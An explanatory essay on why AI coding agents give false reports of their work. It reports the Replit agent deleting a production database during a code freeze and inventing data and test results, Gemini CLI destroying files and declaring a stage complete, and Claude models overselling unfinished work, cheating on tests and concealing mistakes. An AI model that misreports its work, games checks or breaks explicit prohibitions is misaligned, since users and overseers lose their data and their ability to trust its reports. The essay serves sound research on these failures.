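# Why coding agents misreport their work: a trained tendency to claim success or accumulating errors

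## Coding agents and two incidents with false reports

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands, reading their output and deciding what to do next. It edits the files itself, runs the program to see whether it works, and writes the user a message when it stops, whereas a chatbot gives the user code to copy. Examples include Replit's Agent, Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor. Professional developers use them, and so do people who have never written code and have no practical way to inspect the result.

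Those messages are sometimes false. Agents have said they finished jobs that had failed, and have filled databases with invented people. In a false report, the agent tells the user that it did, checked or found something, but the session record or the actual state of the system does not support the claim. The remedy depends on the cause. If training has given the models a habit of claiming success, developers will have to change the training. If agents lose track of events during long jobs, clearer error messages, more checks and shorter jobs should help. Two incidents in July 2025 brought the problem to wide attention, and their records show how hard it is to infer the cause from a single case.

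### The loop, the context window and the closing message

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or start a program, so a coding agent pairs the model with an ordinary program that runs commands for it. Suppose a user reports that the sign-up page crashes when somebody leaves the email field blank. The program sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of the commands the model may use. The model writes a command, perhaps a search for the code behind the sign-up page. The program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The model then writes its next command, which might open a file, change some lines or run the tests. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a command.

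Much of an agent's usefulness comes from repeating this loop. A first attempt at a piece of code often calls a function that does not exist, and the next attempt uses the error message to correct it. The loop can also catch worse mistakes. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on the site frontpage, a user called gpm posted part of a session in which Claude tried to remove one unused function and deleted the entire source file. Without any intervention from the user, it then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and undid the deletion with the project's version-control system, which keeps earlier states of the code.

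The model works almost entirely from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. For an agent, this text grows with each turn and holds the user's instructions, the agent's earlier commands and messages, including its errors, and the output that came back. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding program usually drops or condenses the older parts. The model's information about the computer's disk comes from what commands have printed, which may not match what is on the disk. The same user had come across tools that did not tell the model whether a command had failed, tools that cut a command's output until it was useless, and an editor that left out the contents of a file it should have sent. An agent can therefore be wrong about the machine even when each of its steps follows sensibly from the text it has.

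Prohibitions are also part of the context. The model takes an instruction such as "Do not touch the live data" into account when it writes the next command, but nothing else prevents a forbidden command from running unless the surrounding program blocks it.

A session's transcript is its full record: the instructions, the model's written reasoning if the product keeps it, the commands, their outputs and the messages to the user. Few users read the transcript. They read the closing message, which may be a few lines long after hundreds of commands. The model writes that message the same way it writes everything else, and the basic loop has no step that checks it against the transcript. An agent that could not repair the sign-up page may say so, which is an honest failure. It may instead say that the tests pass when it never ran them, which is a false report. A false report is a fabrication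 if it includes a specific value, record or result that the agent never obtained, such as a response time it never measured.

Training shapes what a model writes at each of these points. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the kinds of output that led to high scores more likely. For programming tasks the grader is often a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the software's behaviour. Outcome-graded reinforcement learning scores only the final result, so two attempts that both end in passing code get the same score, even if the model found the fault by careful diagnosis in one and by a lucky guess in the other. The truth of the closing message doesn't affect the score either, unless the designers grade it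 separately. This raises the suspicion that such training could reward claims of success regardless of their truth.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software founders, began working with Replit's agent around 10 July 2025 and posted about it on X almost daily. He was building a web front end for a database of business contacts by "vibe coding", which means describing what he wanted in ordinary language and leaving the code to the agent. Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

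A production database holds an application's live data, and developers normally try out changes on a separate copy. Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported, so a command that the agent ran during development acted on the live records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Standing instructions in the project's replit.md file required the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Only such written instructions enforced the freeze. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes a true freeze as impossible within Replit's architecture. When Lemkin tried to impose one again on 20 July, the agent broke it in the first exchange of the day, according to The Register's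 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Replit has since changed the design. According to its current documentation, the agent for most apps reads production data through a read-only copy.

During the July freeze, the agent ran "npm run db:push", a command that in most projects changes the database's structure to match the code. The live records disappeared. By the agent's own count, they covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss afterwards. One of his posts threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database since his last session, and according to Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project to find the records gone.

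The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his. This false statement nearly made the loss permanent, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained the mistake in a reply quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent's answer was confident, but ignorance is enough to explain why it was false. Fortune reported that Lemkin himself allowed that the agent might have made the answer up or might simply not have known.

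According to the reported dates, the agent began fabricating information before it deleted the data. Many accounts reversed the order, saying it destroyed the data and then made up records to hide the fact. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, described the assistant as trying "to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data". In *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil dates the first fabrications to day four, which was 13 July by TechTarget's count. By then the agent was generating fake reports, inventing people, and overwriting real database entries with fake ones, and it had built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. Gil also reports that on day seven the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive".

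On day eight, 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and "lying about our unit test". TechTarget and The Register both place this complaint before the deletion, and Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* dates the behaviour to the day before the deletion. In a day-nine post about the previous day, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin recalled that he and the agent had rewritten the core pages by evening, "And then -- it deleted our production database." The outlets' dates sometimes differ by a day, perhaps because of time zones, but none that dates both events puts the deletion first.

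So the inventions on days four to eight cannot have been a cover-up of the deletion. If they covered anything up, it was bugs, which is what Lemkin said at the time. The Register also mentions a database of 4,000 fictional people, which Lemkin described in a video on LinkedIn, but gives no date for its creation. It may be the invention of day four or a later one. It is also somewhat unclear what the often-cited eleven warnings in capital letters were about. Lemkin mentioned them in a remark that The Register quotes just after the fictional people, while SaaStr's later account connects them to the code freeze.

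The screenshots show the agent's chat messages, not database logs. They include its statement that "the database appears empty", the name of the command, the admission, the counts of lost records and the claim about rollback. Masad independently confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The fake reports and the claims about the unit test are known mostly through Lemkin's descriptions, and The Stack noted that he posted neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events. Without the test output, an outsider cannot tell whether the agent ran the test and misstated the result, misread a test that checked the wrong thing, or never ran it. The invented people are also hard to judge, because programmers routinely fill an unfinished app with made-up entries to see how the pages look, and such entries are fabrications only if somebody passes them off as real.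 Gil's report that fake entries overwrote real ones makes this innocent explanation less plausible, but it does not establish what the agent told Lemkin about each entry.

Lemkin inferred that the agent "hid" the deletion. The reports quote no message in which it denied deleting the data. Its statement that the database appeared empty could have been an evasion, if it had just emptied the database, or an accurate description of what a query returned. When Lemkin asked it directly about the deletion, it said yes. Its false claim about rollback also made the damage look worse than it was, which an agent trying to conceal the damage would have little reason to do.

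### The Gemini CLI files

The second incident was smaller and better documented. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, the text window where users type instructions to the operating system. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes a post in which he described himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025 and links to Gupta's bug report and to what it calls a "purported" record of the full conversation.

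Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new sub-folder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) relays his analysis of what happened next. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran "mkdir" to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.

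The outcome depended on how the Windows "move" command handles a missing folder. If a user moves notes.txt to "archive" and a folder called archive exists, the file goes into the folder. If no such folder exists, Windows renames the file "archive". If the user then moves budget.txt to "archive", Windows renames that file too, and it replaces the first. The agent moved the files one at a time, so each replaced the one before it, and only the last file was left.

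*Remediation*, an essay by the software engineer Vanlightly on how agents recover from their mistakes, reports that after the moves the agent listed the contents of the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete. The declaration was false but had some basis, because the original folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. The agent could have caught the problem by listing the contents of the destination, or by checking straight after "mkdir" that the folder was there. Gupta singled out the lack of this second check, which programmers call a read-after-write check, as the core failure.

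Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to put everything back. The agent tried to move files out of a folder that had never existed, and those commands failed too. Only then did it write the confession that made the case famous, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", along with a diagnosis quoted by frontpage. The agent wrote that the "mkdir" command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread its move commands as successful. It added that the files had gone to an unknown location and that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder.

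The transcript, which Vanlightly read, contains the commands, the completion message and the failed attempts at reversal. Gupta inferred the overwriting from how the move command behaves. His inference fits the outcome but differs from the agent's own version, in which the files were somewhere out of reach. Gupta also used the language of distress, describing an agent "completely disoriented" and its "frantic attempts to reconcile its internal state with external reality". Vanlightly described the same idea more drily as a drift between the agent's model of the world and the world. Both descriptions already imply a theory of the cause. The transcript supports part of that theory, since the agent's commands relied on a folder that did not exist in the file system.

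### Why "I panicked" explains little

Press coverage of the Replit case relied on one line from the agent, which heise online quotes from the screenshots. The agent wrote that it had run the command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Read as testimony, the line explains why the agent ran the command.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the surrounding program adds the question to the context and the model writes a continuation. Nothing ensures that this continuation reflects the computation that chose the earlier command. The model can reread the command and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. Beyond that, it composes an explanation that fits the context, and it has learned from a great deal of human writing in which people explain their disasters by saying they panicked.

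Lemkin's question was leading. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked whether the agent had deleted the "entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent's answer listed the same charge and aggravating circumstances. When asked to score its own conduct out of 100, the agent gave itself 95 for severity, a number it could hardly have drawn from anything that happened in the session.

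Some of the confession's claims can be checked, and two of them are wrong. The agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," in a line that Fortune quotes, but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. It also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, which the rollback disproved. The confession gives more than one motive. In one version the agent panicked, but Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reports from the same screenshots that the agent had assumed the command would be safe, which is a different mistake. In both versions, the database looked empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. A query may have failed, or an earlier step may have already done the damage. We can't tell from the confession, but we could from a log of the queries.

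Users in the Hacker News thread on Gupta's case disagreed about how useful such answers are. chowells argued that an agent asked for its reasons will only imitate how a human might answer. gpm replied that the agent can at least read its context, which may be very long and which some products hide from the user, so its guess about what went wrong can save time. nullc suggested writing a fake history into the context and asking the model why it did those things, and said it would justify actions it never took. This forum anecdote proves little, but if a model explains invented actions as fluently as real ones, a fluent explanation is not evidence that the model has access to the cause of its actions.

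An agent's confession is fair evidence about events recorded in its context but poor evidence about why they happened. Gemini CLI's diagnosis of a failed "mkdir" was useful because Gupta could test it against the disk, but there is nothing to test Replit's "panic" against. The same is true of a later case that lifeof_jer described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, and when asked to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated. The list shows that the agent could find the rules afterwards, but not why they didn't stop the command.

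### Two explanations

On the trained-tendency account, false reports come from a stable disposition to claim success that the models acquired in training. This disposition should appear whenever an agent cannot finish a job, early in a session as well as late. In the Replit case, the relevant evidence on this account comes from days four to eight, when invented people, false status reports and claims about tests made a faulty app look sound; the deletion is a separate mistake. In the Gemini CLI case, the evidence is the agent's announcement that the stage was complete, which it made without checking the destination. The Replit agent's false claim about rollback fits this account poorly because it exaggerated a failure.

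The error-cascade account holds that false reports come from mistakes that build on one another within a session until the agent's context no longer matches the actual state of the machine. The agent then reports to the user, and attempts repairs, based on that wrong description. The Gemini CLI case is close to a pure example, since one unnoticed failure of "mkdir" led to the overwritten files, the false completion message and an attempt to undo the damage that could not succeed. For Replit, the account would start with the bugs of the first days and follow them through patches on top of earlier patches, fake entries that the agent wrote into the same database it later queried, and an apparently empty result just before the destructive command. The account has difficulty explaining day four, when the agent was already inventing people even though mistakes had had less time to accumulate.

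## The case for a trained tendency to claim success

According to the trained-tendency account, models will learn to make false claims of success if graders accept enough of them when scoring work during training. Neither the developers nor the model has to intend this. A student who gets good marks for confident essays about books he hasn't finished may pick up the same habit without deciding to deceive anyone.

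### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent has failed at a training task and is about to write its closing message. If it admits the failure, it earns a score of h. If it claims success, the grader catches the false claim with probability d, and the agent loses c. Otherwise the grader accepts the claim and the agent earns 1, the same as for a real success. The average score for a false claim is (1 − d) − dc, so claiming success pays when

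(1 − d) − dc > h

If an honest failure scores nothing (h = 0) and a caught false claim carries no penalty (c = 0), lying scores higher on average than honesty for every d below 1. Even with a grader that catches 95% of false claims, lying averages 0.05 and honesty 0. If h is still 0 but the penalty for a caught claim equals the reward for an accepted one (c = 1), lying scores higher only when d is below 0.5. In general, lying scores higher when d < (1 − h)/(1 + c), so credit for honesty lowers the threshold, as punishment does. With c = 1 and h = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. A plain pass-or-fail score has c = 0 and h = 0, the combination most favourable to false claims.

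A weak grader also reduces the reward for doing real work. Suppose an agent will claim success whatever happens, and a real attempt would succeed with probability p. Making the attempt raises the agent's average score by only pd(1 + c), compared with claiming success and doing nothing. If p = 0.7, d = 0.1 and c = 0, the gain is 0.07, which a small penalty for long answers would cancel. A model can therefore learn to skip work it is able to do.

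Halstead and Westover describe a case of this kind. A user tells a model to reach its answer by a particular procedure, such as trying every possible factor of a number, and the model takes a shortcut. The reward model, which scores the output, has no access to the reasoning, so other things being equal it will give the highest rating to an answer that claims to have followed the procedure. But if the answer is wrong, the model would probably score better by admitting that it had not tried all the factors. Lying therefore helps only if the shortcut gives the same answer as the full procedure. Consistent with this, OpenAI's o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when the prompt included a comment about the number being prime.

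### Hidden tests do not read the closing message

The calculation holds only if the grader reads the agent's claim. In much programming training, the score comes from hidden tests, which only run the code. An agent whose code fails gets zero whether it admits the failure or claims success, so this training does not directly reward false claims of success.

The tendency could still come from tasks on which a person or another model reads the report. A research project, a design document or a large change to a program without good tests is hard to score automatically, so the grader may have to rely largely on the agent's own description. On such tasks d is low and the wording of the report affects the grade.

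Alternatively, the tendency could generalise from shortcuts that have nothing to do with reports. NIST, the US standards agency, describes several that evaluators have caught. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by finding an existing answer. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. These are examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A model that learns to make failing code look correct may learn more generally to make failure look like success. Only experiments that vary the training can show whether the habit spreads to reports.

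The idea is older than the current coding agents. *Why is o1 so deceptive?* discusses an early OpenAI reasoning model that was suspected of making up references when asked for them, even though it could recognise that the user wanted real ones. The essay credits a researcher named Sahil with the hypothesis that training had rewarded plausible answers. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, a later OpenAI model, made up actions it claimed to have taken, such as running code it had no means of running. Transluce suggested that training graded on outcomes was one of several possible causes.

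### What Greenblatt saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed version of this account in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He based it mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave them large, difficult jobs, often through a program in which a planning agent hands tasks to other agents without human involvement. He expected the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

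One job was to convert a program to asynchronous functions, which let it do other work while it waits, and to allow interruptions at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. It did not add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed because they ran code the agent hadn't changed. In its message, the agent presented the unfinished work as a design choice, an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually implemented the change, it said it hadn't. He told it to remove the old versions, and it again did part of the job without mentioning the rest.

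In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told the user the task was done. When the user asked about the failure later, the agent acknowledged it. Unlike the Gemini CLI agent, this one had a plain statement of failure in its context.

Greenblatt also struggled to make Opus 4.5 finish its work. It often ignored instructions to be thorough. He then let it stop only after it printed a sentence promising that it had completed both the task and a checklist, but it sometimes printed the sentence when this was untrue. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing parts, Opus cited time limits that did not exist or relabelled the parts as future work. It responded much better when a human user merely hinted that something should be done.

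Opus 4.6 left jobs badly unfinished less often, but he saw it cheat much more, perhaps because he had moved on to harder tasks. On some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. When he asked one agent to merge several approaches to a problem, it didn't mention that one of them got its high score by cheating, so he wasted time tuning the result. The agent admitted this immediately when asked.

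He writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, yet he calls the checklist sentence "clearly a lie". The two statements are compatible only if a model can write a false sentence without anything like a deliberate intention to deceive, which is roughly what he believes.

### Why he blames the grading

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how training grades hard-to-check tasks. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically difficult, easy to get wrong and awkward to check with a program. He guesses that training rewarded skipping them without saying so, because an attempt might have visibly failed. He also noticed that the agents tended to run narrow tests that were likely to pass, rather than tests of the whole program that might have exposed a fault. Training may also have rewarded finishing early, if it penalised length or cut off attempts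 that ran out of context.

The LessWrong notice recommending *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reproduced with the discussion under the post, gives the general argument. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their outputs apart. On a hard-to-check task, a model gets the same reward for looking successful as for being successful, and looking successful takes less effort. When a task is easy to check, the same model has to succeed to look successful, so it appears to behave well.

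Greenblatt infers this from the models' behaviour and offers no training data that would confirm it. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do and is less competent at loosely specified tasks. He suspects that Anthropic's models had relatively more training on tasks that are hard to grade, which could have made them both more useful on such work and more inclined to misrepresent it. He is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers corrected every faulty reward in the existing training tasks. Some tasks may reward overselling because of how they are structured, and the behaviour could then spread to other tasks.

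Several of Greenblatt's examples could also come from a lack of ability. An agent that quietly relaxes a difficult constraint may not have understood it. One that misses a glaring flaw in a dataset may be a poor reviewer, and one that never tests a whole program may have poor judgement about testing. He concedes all of this. In a reply, Wei Dai distinguished an AI that doesn't try hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. He suggested that innocent mistakes might be the more serious safety problem, because users can already see signs of poor effort on easy tasks, while a sincere wrong answer may look right to both humans and the AI.

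Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, lists similar alternatives. Training may give a model too little feedback to learn good methods in areas that are hard to check, so its work there is sloppy, or the model may hardly try in those areas. Mallen also thinks that much of what Greenblatt saw probably arose because his tasks were so difficult, perhaps because a model that cannot succeed honestly can only cheat or lie. This is consistent with the incentive calculation, in which the incentive to lie arises after a failure. But very difficult tasks also tend to produce long sessions full of errors, which makes it hard to tell the two explanations of false reports apart.

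### A bundle of habits

Greenblatt calls the disposition "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work appear successful across many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other aims. He attributes it to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning and made-up explanations. He doubts that a single goal lies behind it, and he does not think it is deliberate sabotage.

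Greenblatt's best evidence is that agents readily admit the truth. When asked whether they completed all the instructions, they typically say at once that they did not. An agent that planned to deceive its user would probably keep up the story. OpenAI found something similar with a proof-of-concept model that reports separately on whether it followed its instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that this model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. Admissions still call for some caution, because a direct question hints at the expected answer, as Lemkin's question to the Replit agent did. Greenblatt also reports that an agent asked to look for issues sometimes took the request as a sign that there was one.

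Other models have reasoned openly about their scores. OpenAI published an excerpt in which a model works out how "to maximize final reward" and writes that it wants to pass. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought he had understated the case, because everything he described could come from models trying as hard as they can to do what training would reward. Mallen calls such motivations fitness-seeking. They include wanting a high reward or wanting developers to deploy the model, and he allows that a model may have them only in part.

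A lab employee whom other commenters call Sam took the opposite side. He accepted Greenblatt's observations and said the post had persuaded him that the behaviour was more common than he had thought. But he attributed it to learned heuristics, and argued that current models generally do not plan to cover up their mistakes. Greenblatt mostly agreed, though he suspected that some actions that make mistakes less visible are partly intentional. As a counterexample, both discussed early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, which had actively concealed mistakes in rare cases. Sam called this terrifying to read about but doubted that the final model still did it. A commenter also quoted a case from an Anthropic report in which Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that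 checking would cause further delay.

The trained-tendency account of false reports does not depend on whether the tendency is a habit or a plan. Either would be present before the session begins, and both would bias reports in the same direction. The difference would show more in how a model responds to a direct question or to the prospect of getting caught.

### Replies from users and later measurements

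Other users in the discussion recognised the pattern. One said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in Claude Code and then called the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. Another said that the bad behaviour clustered around a "demoralized" state that followed setbacks and negative feedback, and that presenting failed tests as useful information helped a surprising amount. This points towards events within the session, as one would expect if false reports grew out of accumulated failure. But a fixed tendency could produce the same clustering if setbacks trigger it.

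Greenblatt's post led Transluce to look for the behaviour in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. It defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture than the transcript supports, when the agent had accurate information available. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

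An overselling case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and the rubric excluded claims that the agent had some basis to believe. This leaves out many innocent errors, so the 1.8% fits the trained-tendency account better than a count of all false statements would. It is a share of all sessions, including those in which the work succeeded and there was nothing to hide, so the share among failed sessions is presumably higher. Transluce warns that the judges had trouble with lies by omission, which require checking the whole transcript, and that the figures can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

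The rate of misreporting is weak evidence of its cause, as one severe case shows. An agent was supposed to interview a user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned a message saying that the user had answered but containing no answer. After each call, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning. It saved these fabricated choices in a file of decisions and presented them to the user, who was confused about where they had come from. Since the choices already appeared in its reasoning, the agent does not seem to have known the truth and reported something else. It may have learned in training to produce a complete-looking result whatever the tools return, or it may have misread the first empty reply and then followed its own example fifteen times.

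Advani (2026) measured "false success" by a different standard, comparing an agent's claim of completion with the state of the environment. If an agent tells a customer it has submitted a return request and no such request exists, that counts as a false success whether or not the agent could have known. This method catches false reports that a transcript alone would not reveal, but it also includes honest mistakes. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents a benchmark with five types of task for behaviour closer to deliberate invention, such as claiming that a download succeeded and handing over a made-up file.

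### What the account predicts

If training produced the tendency to claim success, the agent has it before making its first mistake. Even in a short session with few earlier errors, an agent that meets one obstacle and receives a clear error message should therefore still claim success at a noticeable rate. Greenblatt's experience does not fit this well, because Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and oversell its work near the end of its context window. He suggests that it had learned to finish before it ran out of room. That may be right, but accumulating errors would also produce late false reports, so researchers need to measure how the rate of false reports changes with the amount of context used while holding the task constant.

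If the account is right, false reports should also tend to make the work look successful. Simple confusion should sometimes produce the opposite mistake, like the Replit agent's false claim about rollback. What looks like success depends on the job. The head of a company that uses AI to find security flaws wrote in the discussion that when the AI finds nothing, it reports trivial non-problems, apparently because an empty report looks like a failure. To test the account fairly, researchers would have to say in advance which report would look successful, because otherwise almost any result could be made to fit.

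Even a strong lean towards success in agents' misreports would not prove a trained tendency, because honest errors in closing messages will lean that way too. An agent that wrongly believes it has failed usually keeps working and may discover its mistake, while one that wrongly believes it has succeeded stops and writes its closing message. The lean is more informative when the agent has already received clear evidence of failure, as with the script that set up Greenblatt's machines.

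Finally, the rate of false reports should depend on training. Models that learned from graders with a higher d, a larger c or more credit for honest failure should make fewer false reports on the same tasks with the same tools. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. A commenter on Greenblatt's post had heard from a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks about new rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. The commenter later found that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was less prone to doing only part of the work. But new training can also make a model more capable and so leave it fewer failures to misreport. A proper comparison would look at how models report the tasks they still cannot do.

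Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within the year to April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main limits on the models' usefulness. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the new models as his were for the old ones. He was less confident that overselling would improve than that stopping early without good reason would, and he thought similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the work.

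## The case for accumulating errors

The error-cascade account does not assume that agents are biased towards claiming success. In its simplest version, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If mistakes go unnoticed and accumulate over a session, that would explain why agents seem dependable on small jobs and unreliable on large ones.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of getting through t steps is p^t. With p = 0.99, it completes a 10-step job about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the longest job, H, that the agent completes with probability s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

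H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 raises H to about 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes jobs ten times as long feasible. A small drop in accuracy has a similarly large effect. If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps of a 100-step job and 3% for the rest, the chance of success is 0.99^50 × 0.97^50, or about 13%.

With a constant error rate, step 90 is no more likely to go wrong than step 2, and long jobs fail more often only because they have more steps. A cascade requires another effect, such as early mistakes making later ones more likely. The jump from 1% to 3% represents this effect.

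The formula also ignores that coding agents often fix their own mistakes. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong and the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors. That leaves an unnoticed error in 0.5% of steps, and a 100-step session has a 39% chance of containing at least one. These errors matter most for false reports, because an agent can't disclose a mistake it doesn't know about.

### Models that repeat their own errors

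Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate rises during a long job. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct answers after them are 12 and 7. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

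The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall was not simply the result of an early mistake making every later total wrong.

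Accuracy might have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, and that decline must come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and because the number of turns was unchanged, the errors were responsible for this further decline. This second effect is self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors.

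Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples, and larger models are better at it.

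Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete the task correctly instead of continuing the pattern. If so, the kind of training that critics blame for false claims of success also protects models from one source of error. Another possible reason is that the program removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they handled each turn separately. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

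Current coding agents generally use models that reason in this way, so self-conditioning in its strict form probably explains less of their behaviour than it would have in older models. But errors in the running sum are unusually easy to correct, because all the words and numbers are still in the context and the model can recalculate the total. A coding agent can't work out from its context whether a file exists, so it has to rely on what it wrote earlier or check the disk.

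Asking models to check their previous totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Trimming the history worked better. When Gemma3 12B was given only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and it did better the shorter the history was. Trimming suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but removing a coding agent's early turns might also remove the user's instructions about what not to do.

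Sinha and colleagues also looked at more realistic tasks, reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to find agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to do.

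### A wrong value that stays wrong

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (October 2026) tested which part of a long task breaks first. The model, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it wrote the number of records so far, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied string of characters. On each of two machines, the count was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. The effect on the codes and sums was far smaller, and may have been zero. The model still handled each new record competently, but it carried a wrong count from line to line.

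A second experiment left out the irrelevant text. Serval added 10 to a single count in the model's history and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model's counts were still too high by 10 after 16 to 20 steps. But when a line giving the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

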